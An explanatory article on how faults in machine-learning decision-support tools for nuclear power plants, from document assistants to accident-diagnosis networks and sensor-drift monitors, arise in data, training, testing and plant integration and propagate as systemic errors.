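# How errors in AI decision support spread through the life of a nuclear power plant

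## What do learned components do in a nuclear plant, and what is a systemic error?

A nuclear power plant makes electricity from the heat of a controlled chain reaction, and running it safely mostly means making sure this heat is always removed. Plant staff now do part of their work with software that learns from data. Such software can search safety documents, sort defect reports, flag suspect regions in weld scans, or forecast how a reactor core will behave over the coming months. A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote explicitly. Most learned components in today's plants are *decision support*, meaning that they inform or advise a person who keeps the authority to decide.

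AI applications for nuclear power plants predate today's language models. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish radiation safety regulator, cites examples from the 1990s and 2000s. The uses it lists include estimating the probability of an event from past accidents and failures, comparing ways to reduce a risk, and detecting abnormal sensor readings. According to the review, most earlier applications fitted only specific, detailed scenarios. How much an error in such a tool matters depends on the checks between its output and the reactor.

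### How a pressurised water reactor stays safe

Most of the world's power reactors are pressurised water reactors. Pumps drive water through the core at roughly 155 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 300 °C. In the steam generators, this water heats a separate circuit of water through the walls of thousands of thin tubes. The water in that circuit boils, and the steam drives the turbine.

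Stopping the chain reaction is easier than removing the heat that the fuel produces afterwards. Several independent sets of sensors, often four, measure quantities such as pressure, temperature and neutron flux. When enough of them (typically two of the four) read beyond a limit, the protection system automatically cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. After shutdown, the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts still produces about 180 megawatts just after shutdown, and more than 10 megawatts a day later. If nothing carries that heat away, the water around the fuel boils off, and the fuel overheats and can melt, which engineers call core damage.

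Suppose the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stop and nobody can restart them. The water level drops, the protection system shuts the reactor down, and auxiliary feedwater pumps start automatically. If these fail too, operators can inject cold water straight into the reactor circuit and let steam out through relief valves. If that also fails and the core melts, a containment building of steel and concrete is meant to hold in the radioactive material, and there are emergency plans for the people who live nearby. This arrangement is called *defence in depth*. It uses successive layers of protection so that a single failure does not cause an accident. Within a layer, designers add redundancy, meaning more pumps, sensors or diesel generators than the job needs.

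Operators are one of the layers. They follow written emergency procedures. In several countries, designers aim for a plant that needs no human action in the first half hour of an accident, so that operators have time to work out what has happened.

Regulators also divide a plant's equipment by its importance. Safety systems shut the reactor down, cool it or contain radioactivity, and they have to meet strict rules on quality, testing and independence. The American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations* (2026) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to amend the operating licences of the two Limerick reactors so that Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, could replace their analogue safety instrumentation with a digital system. (A digital protection system can run entirely on fixed logic, without learned components.) Non-safety systems, such as turbine controls,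 maintenance databases and office software, face lighter requirements, and the learned components now in use are almost entirely in these systems. Because equipment is classified by its function and not its influence, a non-safety component can still affect safety systems. For example, a text classifier on an office server can affect which safety pump gets repaired this week.

### What plants use in late 2026

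Document assistants have spread fastest. On 18 August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian software company, announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the North American fleet to plants that belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute. One part of NIVA answers plain-language questions from industry guidance. Another finds records of past events that resemble the one an engineer is investigating. A troubleshooting module is behind schedule. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides for an NRC symposium in March, listed the module for the second quarter and described its job as drafting plans for degraded components or system conditions. In August, Atomic Canyon was still aiming for a pilot later in the year.

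NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation. A retrieval model turns the user's question and the stored passages into lists of numbers, and software picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A language model then writes an answer from those passages and cites them. Atomic Canyon trained its retrieval models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). An answer can go wrong because the search retrieved the wrong record or because the language model misstated the right one. Citations help readers catch misstatements, since they can compare the answer with the cited record, but do little when the search missed the record they needed.

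*How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to bring in AI this year and that most took it. This is probably a loose count of uptake, since it would include both a plant where a few engineers have a login and a plant that runs its daily meetings on the tool.

The same article mentions the condition reports that plants produce about every problem, from a cracked sidewalk to a fault in the reactor. Staff have to sort these reports by their significance for safety, and a misclassified report can delay a repair. Nuclearn, an Arizona company, sells a product for this work called CAP AI, after the corrective action programme, the process that handles such reports. Nuclearn (2026) claims live deployments at dozens of reactors, but that figure covers all its products. Larger operators also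 build their own tools. Employees of Southern Nuclear have made AI agents for maintenance, operations and performance reviews, and the American Nuclear Society's *Power & Operations* (2025) reports thousands of documented uses across that fleet.

Plants also use learned components on data other than text. In July 2026 Nuclearn launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor readings with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help engineers judge whether an alarm points to a real equipment problem. The company says the tool is already in use at several plants and has significantly improved response times, but gives no figures. Forecasting tools have a longer record. The U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024) announced machine-learning tools at two Constellation plants. Their vendor, Blue Wave AI Labs, says Constellation has since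 built the tools' forecasts into fuel-cycle design. One tool predicts the eigenvalue, a measure of how close a simulated core is to a self-sustaining chain reaction. These tools serve boiling water reactors, where the water turns to steam in the core; the American Public Power Association described a version for pressurised water reactors as work in progress.

Learned components have undergone their most demanding public test in the inspection of welds and nozzles. Control-rod drives pass through nozzles in the head of the reactor vessel, and inspectors use ultrasound to check these nozzles for cracks. Energy Central reports that the utility Vattenfall completed the first fully qualified AI-assisted inspection of this kind at Ringhals 3 in Sweden. ASNT, the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, appears to describe the same system, and says that EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw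 developed it and the Swedish Qualification Centre approved it. In the United States, PNNL (2025), a national laboratory working for the NRC, judged in June 2025 that learned systems were close to passing the corresponding ultrasonic tests. Automated analysis was already helping inspectors with another kind of scan, eddy current testing of steam generator tubes.

EPRI (2025) sketched how such a qualification could run. The developers hand over the model, which is then frozen, and it flags areas for review in pre-recorded scans. If it misses any flawed region, it fails. If it flags them all, a human candidate examines the flagged areas and decides which contain flaws, and the examiners apply the usual criteria for detections and false alarms. The strict first step makes sense because the inspector may never see a crack in an unflagged record. EPRI's *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections*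 (2022) describes a prescreening in which the inspector receives only the records that need attention.

For the other tools, the published numbers are mostly about speed. NuScale (2026), a developer of small reactors, found in a proof of concept that nuclear-specific AI could cut the time spent finding relevant information by up to 80%. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a trial in which a government team turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. Neither number measures how often the output was wrong. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who drafts regulatory and safety documents with AI, says that it gets an expert perhaps 70 to 90% of the way and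 that the expert remains responsible for the result. That is one user's impression, but it suggests that a fair amount is left to correct.

Using AI to diagnose accidents and advise on control is still at the research stage. Working out which pipe has broken while dozens of alarms sound at once is a different task from checking whether a vibration alarm on one pump is genuine, which equipment AI helps with. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have joined a diagnostic program, PRO-AID, to a language model that explains its findings to operators; Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* covers this as a research paper. Nuclearn (2026) lists AI-assisted operator decision support among the things it plans to build with a simulator company. The most far-reaching project is PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous, AI-driven reactor at Idaho National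 Laboratory, which POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes. The project is in some tension with the view of a researcher in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) that the industry will not let AI take control of reactors, though a laboratory demonstration is very different from a commercial plant.

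Vendors present the assistants already in use as aids that do not control the plant. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that the aim is to help workers do more and never to replace them. The IEEE Spectrum article that Slashdot quotes goes further, saying that the language models from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon work under human supervision and stay well away from power plant operations. "Operations" has to mean the controls here, since Equipment AI takes in live plant data and helps staff manage alarms. None of this is an independent audit, but it is consistent with the makers' descriptions of their products, and it means that an error in one of these tools can affect the plant only through a person's decision.

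### Two lifecycles

A plant passes through design, licensing, construction, operation, maintenance, life extension and decommissioning. A learned component has its own lifecycle of data collection, design, training, testing, integration, use, updating and retirement. *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) starts the nuclear lifecycle earlier, with uranium mining and fuel manufacture, and identifies possible uses for machine learning from those stages through to spent fuel treatment. The table shows some points where the two lifecycles meet.

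| Plant stage | Learned component | Model stage at that point | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Surrogate model: a fast learned approximation of a slower physics simulation | Training on simulation runs, then use | Design engineers |
| Licensing | Language model that drafts application documents | Use | The applicant's engineers, then the regulator |
| Operation | Defect-report classifier | Use, with updating as new reports come in | Staff who screen the reports |
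| Maintenance | Model that flags regions in ultrasonic scans | Testing, then use in frozen form | Inspectors |
| Life extension | Model of how components degrade | Data collection over decades, then training | Engineers who judge the remaining life |

A plant may operate for sixty years or more, during which it ages, gets new parts and changes its fuel, while a model reflects the data its developers had when they trained it. Freezing the model, as in EPRI's qualification scheme, keeps the test result valid for that version, but the plant drifts away from the training data. Updating the model brings the data up to date but puts the old test result in doubt. Neither option seems to avoid the problem entirely, so someone has to keep retesting the model, and deciding how often to do so, for as long as it stays in use.

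### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is a defect, an *error* is the wrong state that the defect produces, and a *failure* is the loss of a required function. For example, a weld-scanning model may have been trained on data with no examples of one kind of crack. The resulting gap in the model is a fault, called a *latent fault* because it may have no effect for years. The error occurs when a scan shows such a crack and the model does not flag it. The failure occurs if the inspector also misses the crack, because the inspection has then not done what the plant needed it to do.

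Much hardware failure is random. Two identical pumps rarely wear out in the same week, because their bearings wear at slightly different rates and their motors have run for different numbers of hours. This is why redundancy works. A *systemic error* comes from how people made or connected the parts, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. Suppose a model overlooks 1 in 100 of the defects it should flag, and a plant runs a second copy on the same data as a check. Both copies give the same output for the same input, so the pair still overlooks 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 10,000 it would overlook if the copies erred independently. Feeding the second copy from separate sensors would help where noise in one reading caused the miss, but not where a gap in the training data did.

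Errors from language models repeat less exactly, because the same question can produce different answers on different days, but the raised chance of a wrong answer recurs. When plants share an assistant, they all face that raised chance, unlike with a worn bearing, which affects only the plant it is in.

Hardware is not immune to shared causes. A technician can put the wrong lubricant in both pumps, or a flood can reach both rooms. *Common cause failure* is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause, and even a small share of it can dominate the total. Say that each of two pumps fails to start once in 100 demands, and that 5% of those failures have a cause that disables both pumps (again, illustrative figures). The probability that neither pump starts is then

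$$0.05 \times 0.01 + (0.95 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0006$$

which is about six times the 0.0001 that full independence would give. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the shared cause. For copies of a model on the same input, the shared portion is close to 100%.

Analysts combine such figures in a *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), which calculates how often accidents would occur from combinations of equipment failures and human errors. Its best-known result is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. For example, suppose the loss of feedwater described earlier happens once in ten years, the two pumps above are the auxiliary feedwater pumps, and operators fail to cool the core by the remaining route one time in ten. If the pumps fail independently, this sequence contributes 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or one core damage accident in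 a million reactor-years. With the common cause included, it contributes about six in a million. A full assessment adds up many such sequences, and the NRC uses a total of one in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark.

An advisory model does not start or stop pumps, so any effect it has on the core damage frequency comes through numbers already in the calculation, such as the chance that a pump is out of order when the plant needs it or that an operator takes the wrong step.

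## How do data and model design put a fault into a learned component?

Many faults in a learned component are there before anyone installs it. Developers choose the model's input signals, collect and label examples, simulate accidents they have no records of, pick a type of model, train it and test it. A gap left at one step tends to persist through the later ones, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data and have the same gap.

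Most of the examples below are models that diagnose accidents from plant readings, because the research papers on them describe their data and tests in more detail than product announcements do.

### Choosing the signals

A plant or its simulator produces far more readings than a diagnosis model can use. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* describes a model that used 41 of the 2,217 parameters its simulator generated. The developers chose them from emergency procedures and known accident symptoms, which is sensible but limits the model to accidents that show up in those 41.

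Leaving out a signal can make two accidents look alike. In *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to distinguish normal operation, a loss of coolant, a break in a main steam line and the rupture of a steam generator tube. The simpler networks, which scored between 92.5% and 94.7%, often labelled tube ruptures as losses of coolant. The paper attributes this to the similarity of the accidents, since both damage the boundary that holds the reactor's water. The choice of signals may also have contributed, because the 26 used in the study include neither radiation levels nor containment pressure. In a tube rupture, water leaks into the steam circuit and carries radioactivity there, whereas in most other coolant losses it spills into the containment building and raises the pressure.

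The best network in the study still reached 98.8%, so the remaining signals must hold enough information to tell the simulated accidents apart. They may not be enough in a plant with noisier sensors, and testing on more output from the same simulator would not show whether they are.

### Collecting and labelling examples

Plants record a great deal of data, nearly all of it from normal operation. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) describes such records from PUR-1, a working research reactor. They contained outliers, noise and missing values, and reflected operators' habits, since different operators may respond differently to similar conditions. The initial training data came from 47 power cycles of about an hour and a half each, about 74 hours in total. If a few operators were on duty for most of those hours, a model could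 treat their way of raising power as normal and flag a new colleague's way as an anomaly. Testing the model on recordings from the same few operators would not reveal this fault.

Håkansson and Blackett call this problem sample bias, where the examples come from too narrow a group. They distinguish it from measurement bias, where the conditions during data collection differ from those in use, for instance because the sensors were less noisy during collection. They also note that even within one plant, decades of records are often split across separate tools and databases. A developer with access to only some of these may not know what the others contain.

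Models perform worst on cases that are rare in their training data. Tang and colleagues give the example of surface inspection on metal equipment, where rust makes up most of the recorded defects and cracks are among the rare ones. A model trained on these records tends to do well on rust and badly on cracks, although a crack may matter more.

Wrong labels also put faults into a model. Maintenance records usually give the date someone found a defect, which can be weeks after it began. Suppose a pump bearing starts to wear in March and a technician reports it in May. Anyone who labels the vibration readings from these records will mark those from March and April as healthy, and a model trained on them will learn to classify early wear as normal. Testing will not reveal the mistake if the test labels come from the same records. If, for example, 5% of those labels are wrong in a consistent way,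 a model that reproduces every mistake will score 100%, five points higher than a model that is always right.

A simulator avoids this problem because it starts the accident at a known moment, but someone still has to decide how to label each accident. Najar and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, sorted simulated coolant losses into small, medium and large breaks. The breaks ranged from 1% to 100%, so two almost identical breaks must get different labels where one category meets the next. The more accurate of their two networks mistook medium breaks for large ones 163 times, and some of these breaks were probably close to the boundary.

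A data fault can also lead developers into further faults. In the pump example, they might set the alarm threshold just above the highest "healthy" reading, which the worn bearing has already pushed up. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research called this pattern a *data cascade*. They interviewed 53 people who built AI for fields such as health and agriculture, and 92% had experienced at least one cascade. Data quality then received more attention in AI research, and that same year the NeurIPS conference opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. In the nuclear field, Håkansson and Blackett now list checking data for completeness and bias as a separate step before any data go into a model, although they find that guidance on data is lacking.

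### Why accident data come from simulators

Developers cannot break a coolant pipe at a working plant to collect training data. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima happened at reactors of three different designs, so even their combined records would not make a usable training set. Developers therefore use simulators. In one survey that Håkansson and Blackett summarise, 67% of the applications used simulated data.

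Much of this work relies on PCTRAN, a program that simulates a whole plant on an ordinary computer. *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants* presents the Nuclear Power Plant Accident Data (NPPAD), a public collection built with PCTRAN because researchers had no open data on which to compare their methods. NPPAD covers normal operation and 17 kinds of accident, with 96 readings every ten seconds. Najar and Wang and several of the groups below trained their models on it. Sharing data makes results easier to compare, but it also means that a simplification in PCTRAN can produce the same error in models from independent teams.

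One such simplification concerns the core. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, explain that PCTRAN uses point kinetics, which describes the chain reaction with the equation

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{\rho - \beta}{\Lambda}\, n + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \lambda_i C_i$$

Here *n* is the number of neutrons relative to full power, and ρ (reactivity) measures how far the chain reaction is from exactly sustaining itself. A small fraction β of the neutrons appears with a delay, and Λ is the time from one generation of neutrons to the next. The sum adds the delayed neutrons, which come from six groups of fission products with amounts *C<sub>i</sub>* and decay rates λ*<sub>i</sub>*.

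The point kinetics equation uses a single value of *n* for the whole core. If one control rod drops into a real core, power falls most near that rod, and the detectors on that side show a larger drop than the others. The equation cannot produce this difference because it does not include position. Unless the simulator adds the difference by some other formula, its output contains no examples of lopsided power for a model to train on. Point kinetics is a standard approximation for cases where the distribution of power changes little, and Ohemeng and Sheldon report that researchers have validated PCTRAN against the course of the Fukushima accident. The simplification matters mainly in accidents where that distribution changes substantially.

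More elaborate codes have gaps too. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, mention a code for fuel behaviour that does not fully capture the sudden release of gas from the fuel when power changes quickly. A surrogate model trained on that code would have the same gap. The usual test compares the surrogate with the code, but a user of the surrogate cares about the distance to the plant, and

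$$|\text{surrogate} - \text{plant}| \le |\text{surrogate} - \text{code}| + |\text{code} - \text{plant}|$$

The test measures only the first term on the right. Suppose the code underpredicts a temperature by 40 °C in some transient and the surrogate stays within 2 °C of the code (illustrative figures). The surrogate passes its test but also underpredicts the temperature by about 40 °C.

Someone also has to decide which accidents to simulate. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) compares networks on data simulated with one code for one family of accidents at one type of plant. These accidents start with the loss of the component cooling water system, and the researchers chose them because a probabilistic risk assessment had given the family a high frequency of plant damage. This is a reasonable way to use limited computing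 time, but an accident that the assessment underrates may be left out of the training data.

Developers also choose how severe the simulated faults are. In *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization*, Stefenon and Yow (2026) designed a network to avoid mistaking a broken sensor for a plant fault. They simulated malfunctions in PCTRAN at extreme settings, up to 1,000% of normal values, and imitated broken sensors by pasting readings from these malfunctions into normal data. With five signals as input, the network scored above 0.96 on accuracy and three related measures. These scores do not cover small leaks, which are harder to recognise. Stefenon and Yow acknowledge that pasted readings do not reproduce some sensor failures, such as gradual drift.

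Fang and colleagues ran all their scenarios at full power, with breaks of 2.5% to 50%. To make the readings more realistic, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 5%. This noise scatters readings around the right value, unlike the error of a sensor that always reads too high. Stefenon and Yow cite work by Lin and colleagues, who found that networks trained at a single power level overfitted significantly and had limited ability to generalise.

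Models trained on a simulator can lose accuracy on the real machine. There are no recordings of real accidents to test on, so the best available evidence of how much they lose comes from other fields. *FactoryNet* (2026) reports tests of fault detectors that were trained on simulated robot arms and then used on real ones. The tests measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random faulty case higher than a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. Even detectors trained on a simulation of the same arm scored 0.491 and 0.504, about the same as guessing. Adding simulated data to 200 real recordings lowered the score from 0.686 to 0.583. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025), a review, concludes that models trained only on simulations tend to fit an idealised physics and fail in practice.

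The robot simulations were not calibrated against the real arms, whereas engineers check reactor codes against experiments and plant data. The loss for a reactor model is therefore probably smaller, but nobody can say by how much. *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* partly addresses this by testing its method on a real plant fault as well as on PCTRAN data, partly because real readings can be noisier. Such testing helps with faults that plants record, but hardly with severe accidents.

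### Choosing and training the model

The networks of Fang and colleagues end in a step called softmax, which turns the network's scores for four conditions into probabilities that add up to 1 whatever the input. The four conditions are normal operation, a loss of coolant, a steam line break and a tube rupture. If the feedwater pumps fail, the network still classifies the event as one of these four, possibly with high confidence. A test with only those four conditions cannot reveal this fault.

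Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, work on a remedy, so far only partial, in which a classifier can label an input as belonging to none of its known classes. Ohemeng and Sheldon report that Aseeri withheld entire accident families from the NPPAD training data and tested whether methods would recognise them as unfamiliar. The best method scored an AUROC of 0.884, so it would rate an unfamiliar accident as more familiar than a familiar one about 12% of the time.

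Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, usually the average of its errors over all examples. If accidents make up 100 of 10,000 examples, they contribute little to that average. As an illustration, suppose a change to the model would reduce the error on each accident by 0.5 and raise it on each normal example by 0.01. The total error would fall by 50 on the accidents but rise by 99 on the normal examples. Because the change would increase the loss, training would not lead to it, even though it might well be better for the plant. Developers can give the accidents more weight, but they then have to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed accident.

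Simulated data often have the opposite imbalance. Normal operation makes up only 3,300 of the 54,900 samples (6%) in Fang and colleagues' data. If a reading fits all four conditions equally well, the best estimate from these data is a 6% probability of normal operation, but in a plant it would be close to 100%. A model trained on these data would probably give too many false alarms, and a test set with the same proportions would not reveal the problem.

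Scaling the inputs can also introduce a fault. Flow in tonnes per hour has much larger values than water level, so without scaling it would dominate training. A common solution, which Fang and colleagues use, maps each signal's lowest training value to 0 and its highest to 1. If pressure ranges from 60 to 155 bar in the training data, a later reading of 20 bar becomes −0.42, which is outside the range the network was trained on. If the software instead replaces negative values with 0, the reading would look like 60 bar, so a severe accident would look like a milder one.

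Training starts from random values, and Wu and colleagues explain that different starts can lead to different final models. Two such models may score the same in a test but disagree on inputs unlike the training data. Fang and colleagues trained each type of network 20 times to reduce the effect of chance on their comparison. This is good practice for comparing methods, but a plant would install one network, and its engineers cannot tell how that network behaves from an average over 20. Wu and colleagues list the random training process as one of five sources of uncertainty in a model's predictions, along with noisy data, gaps in the data, inputs outside the training range and an unsuitable model. They note that these are hard to separate, so developers who find a large error may not know which step to repeat.

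### How a test can miss the fault

The most common test result is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. Take 10,000 test cases, 100 of which are a rare accident. A model that is right on all 9,900 other cases and on 50 of the 100 accidents has

$$\frac{9{,}900 + 50}{10{,}000} = 99.5\%$$

accuracy and misses half the accidents. A model that never reports the accident at all would still score 99%. The share of real accidents that a model finds, called recall, is 50% for the 99.5% model, so a test report needs to give recall for each accident separately.

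A test also overstates performance if it repeats training data. A simulated accident produces a long series of readings, and neighbouring readings are nearly the same. If developers shuffle all the readings and put 70% of them into the training set, a test reading from the middle of a run has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. The test then mostly measures how well the model has memorised that particular run. This is called *test leakage*, and developers can prevent it by keeping all the readings from a run in either the training set or the test set.

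Najar and Wang put 70% of their 44,639 readings into training, 20% into testing and 10% into validation, and do not mention keeping each run's readings in the same set. Their more accurate network scored 96.98% in training and 96.96% in testing. Leakage could explain such a close match, but so could a fairly simple network with plenty of data. Even with runs kept together, the test would not be very hard, because a break of 30% differs little from the breaks of 29% and 31% that a model may have trained on. Withholding every break above 50% from training would better test how the model handles unfamiliar accidents.

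Fang and colleagues cut their data into two-minute windows that advance by one second, so neighbouring windows share 119 of their 120 seconds. They split the data before cutting the windows, which limits the overlap, but they do not say whether they kept whole runs together. In one place they report choosing settings such as the learning rate by validation loss, and in another by accuracy on the test data. If the second account is right, the 98.8% is partly the result of choosing settings that happened to suit the test set.

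Comparisons between models can mislead in a similar way. Stefenon and Yow tuned their own network but not the methods they compared it with, so some of its lead may come from the tuning. Weak tests also occur outside the nuclear field. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) reports that studies of tools for finding faults in AI software often get strong results within one program but rarely test learned tools on programs left out of training.

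Ohemeng and Sheldon also tested their detector on data other than the simulated accidents. The detector learns the normal pattern of the 96 NPPAD readings and flags any moment too far from it, without identifying the accident. It flagged 96.61% of the accident samples, but only 70.6% for load rejection, in which demand for the plant's electricity is suddenly lost. The researchers then shifted sensor readings by half of their normal standard deviation. The detector flagged 1.5% of these samples, which is indistinguishable from its false alarm rate of 0.98%. The shift was meant to test for deliberate tampering with sensor signals, another cause of wrong outputs, but an ageing sensor could drift just as far.

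A shift this small may do no harm for a while, so the drop from 96.61% to 1.5% does not mean the detector misses accidents. But the drop supports the researchers' explanation that the detector scores well because the accidents in NPPAD are large and distinct. A slowly growing leak could well be harder to detect.

The false alarm rate is also based on little data. NPPAD has only 302 samples of normal operation, taken ten seconds apart, which cover about 50 minutes. The split between training and test data was random, so the normal samples in both probably came from the same 50 minutes. The rate could be quite different at another power level or in another season. Even at 0.98%, a detector that checks the plant every ten seconds would raise about 85 false alarms a day.

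## How does the fault spread once the model is connected to the plant?

A model can pass every test on stored data and still give wrong answers at a plant if its connection to the plant's sensors and databases is faulty. Developers usually prepare the test data themselves, so their tests cover little of that connection. Once the model is running, its errors can spread, because its output may become the input of another model, or its own input a few minutes later.

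### Faults in the connection

A model receives numbers without units. Some mix-ups stand out, such as a reactor pressure of 15.5 (in megapascals) where the model expects 155 (in bar). Others are harder to notice. A pressure sensor can report absolute pressure or gauge pressure, which leaves out the roughly 1 bar of the surrounding air. In the reactor circuit the difference is less than 1%, but in the containment building normal pressure is about 1 bar absolute and 0 bar gauge. Suppose engineers trained a model on absolute pressure and then connected it to a gauge sensor. If a leak doubles the containment pressure to 2 bar absolute, the sensor sends a 1, which was the normal value in training. (This example and the next two are illustrations, not recorded events.)

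Time stamps are unreliable when readings come from computers whose clocks disagree. If the clocks are 30 seconds apart, a model might combine the current coolant flow with a temperature from half a minute ago. This has almost no effect in steady operation, but if the temperature is rising by 0.5 °C a second, the model gets a value that is 15 °C too low. This latent fault appears only in fast events, when accident diagnosis matters most.

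The spacing of readings matters too. Readings in the NPPAD accident data are ten seconds apart, so a leak that lowers pressure by 0.5 bar a second shows up as a 5 bar drop between readings. At a plant that sends a reading every second, the drop would be only 0.5 bar, and a model trained on the NPPAD data to compare successive readings could mistake the leak for one ten times slower. Slow sampling also limits what a model can do, because it loses the rapidly changing part of the signal. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, following fast events such as movements of the core barrel depends on that part, whereas checks on sensor calibration typically need up to one reading a second.

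When a sensor fails, some databases record a 0 or an impossible number, and others repeat the last good reading, which is harder to spot. In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) tested another common solution, replacing the missing readings with the average of the sensor's valid ones. They used a network that estimates fuel temperature from three coolant temperatures, and simulated the failure of one sensor at a time. The estimates held up for the first 10 to 20 seconds, depending on the sensor, and then began to fluctuate drastically, so a check of the output just after the failure would have found nothing wrong.

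A plant can also run the wrong version of a model, or the right version with an old settings file. For example, the first version of a model might be trained on pressures from 60 to 155 bar and the second on pressures from 20 to 160 bar, with each range scaled to between 0 and 1 as described in the previous section. If the plant installs the second version but keeps the first one's scaling, a pressure of 100 bar becomes 0.42, which stands for 79 bar in the second version, and the software runs without any error message.

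Engineers could find most of these faults by running a few cases with known answers through the installed system. They would probably miss the clock fault unless at least one of those cases involved rapid change and used the plant's own time stamps.

### How one drifting sensor distorts other estimates

Sensor readings can be wrong even when the connection is correct. Sensors drift as they age, and technicians usually recalibrate them while the plant is shut down for refuelling. On-line monitoring checks for drift between these shutdowns. According to an NRC review of the technique, an algorithm uses historical plant data to estimate what each sensor should read, and a difference between the estimate and the actual reading reveals a fault. PNNL's *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* adds that the estimate relies on other plant signals and can come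 from a neural network, a physics model or other methods.

A common design is the auto-associative model, which takes in all the readings and produces an estimate for each of them. A drifting sensor therefore affects its own estimate and those of its neighbours. For small changes, let *a<sub>ij</sub>* be the share of a change in sensor *j* that shows up in the estimate for sensor *i*. If only sensor 1 drifts, by an amount δ, the alarm signals (reading minus estimate) change by

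$$r_1 = (1 - a_{11})\,\delta, \qquad r_2 = -a_{21}\,\delta$$

Suppose sensor 1 drifts upwards by 1.0%, and this raises the model's estimate for sensor 1 by 0.3% and its estimate for sensor 2 by 0.2% (illustrative figures). The alarm signal for sensor 1, which is the reading minus the estimate, is then only 0.7%. Sensor 2 is healthy but appears to read 0.2% too low. If the alarm threshold is 1%, sensor 1 has to drift by about 1.4% before it triggers an alarm, and at a drift of 5% sensor 2 triggers one as well.

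Shared drift is harder to detect. Suppose a technician calibrated both sensors against the same faulty instrument, so both read 1.0% too high, and each sensor affects the other's estimate equally. Each alarm signal is now 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5%. The signal tends to shrink as more sensors drift together, because the model has fewer correct readings to compare them with.

*A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) calls the influence of faulty sensors on healthy ones the smearing-out effect, and attributes it to each prediction combining the readings of all the other sensors. In the example where only sensor 1 drifts, leaving a sensor's own reading out of its estimate would restore the full 1.0% signal. But sensor 2 would still look wrong, because its estimate would depend on sensor 1.

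Some figures on how often such methods identify the wrong sensor come from diesel lorries. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) tested a diagnosis system on 31,500 groups of data with artificial sensor faults, and the system raised an alarm for 80.0% of them. An autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its own inputs, then picked out the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, which was the right one in 85.7% of the alarms. Withholding doubtful diagnoses raised the share of correct ones to 91.8%, but the system then issued a diagnosis for only 63.1% of the faulty groups. Smearing is probably not the only cause of the wrong diagnoses, and a reactor's sensors differ from a lorry's.

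Misidentifying the faulty sensor matters more if software acts on the result. *Robust online monitoring for calibration assessment of transmitters and instrumentation* describes research on "virtual sensors", model estimates that could temporarily replace a failing sensor's readings. If such software wrongly replaced sensor 2 in the example, it would swap a correct reading for an estimate about 0.2% too high. It would also remove the mismatch that indicated a problem, because the estimate would replace the reading it had been compared with.

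### When the plant changes

An alarm signal can also appear because the plant has changed. New fuel, new pumps or a higher power rating can alter the normal relationship between readings.

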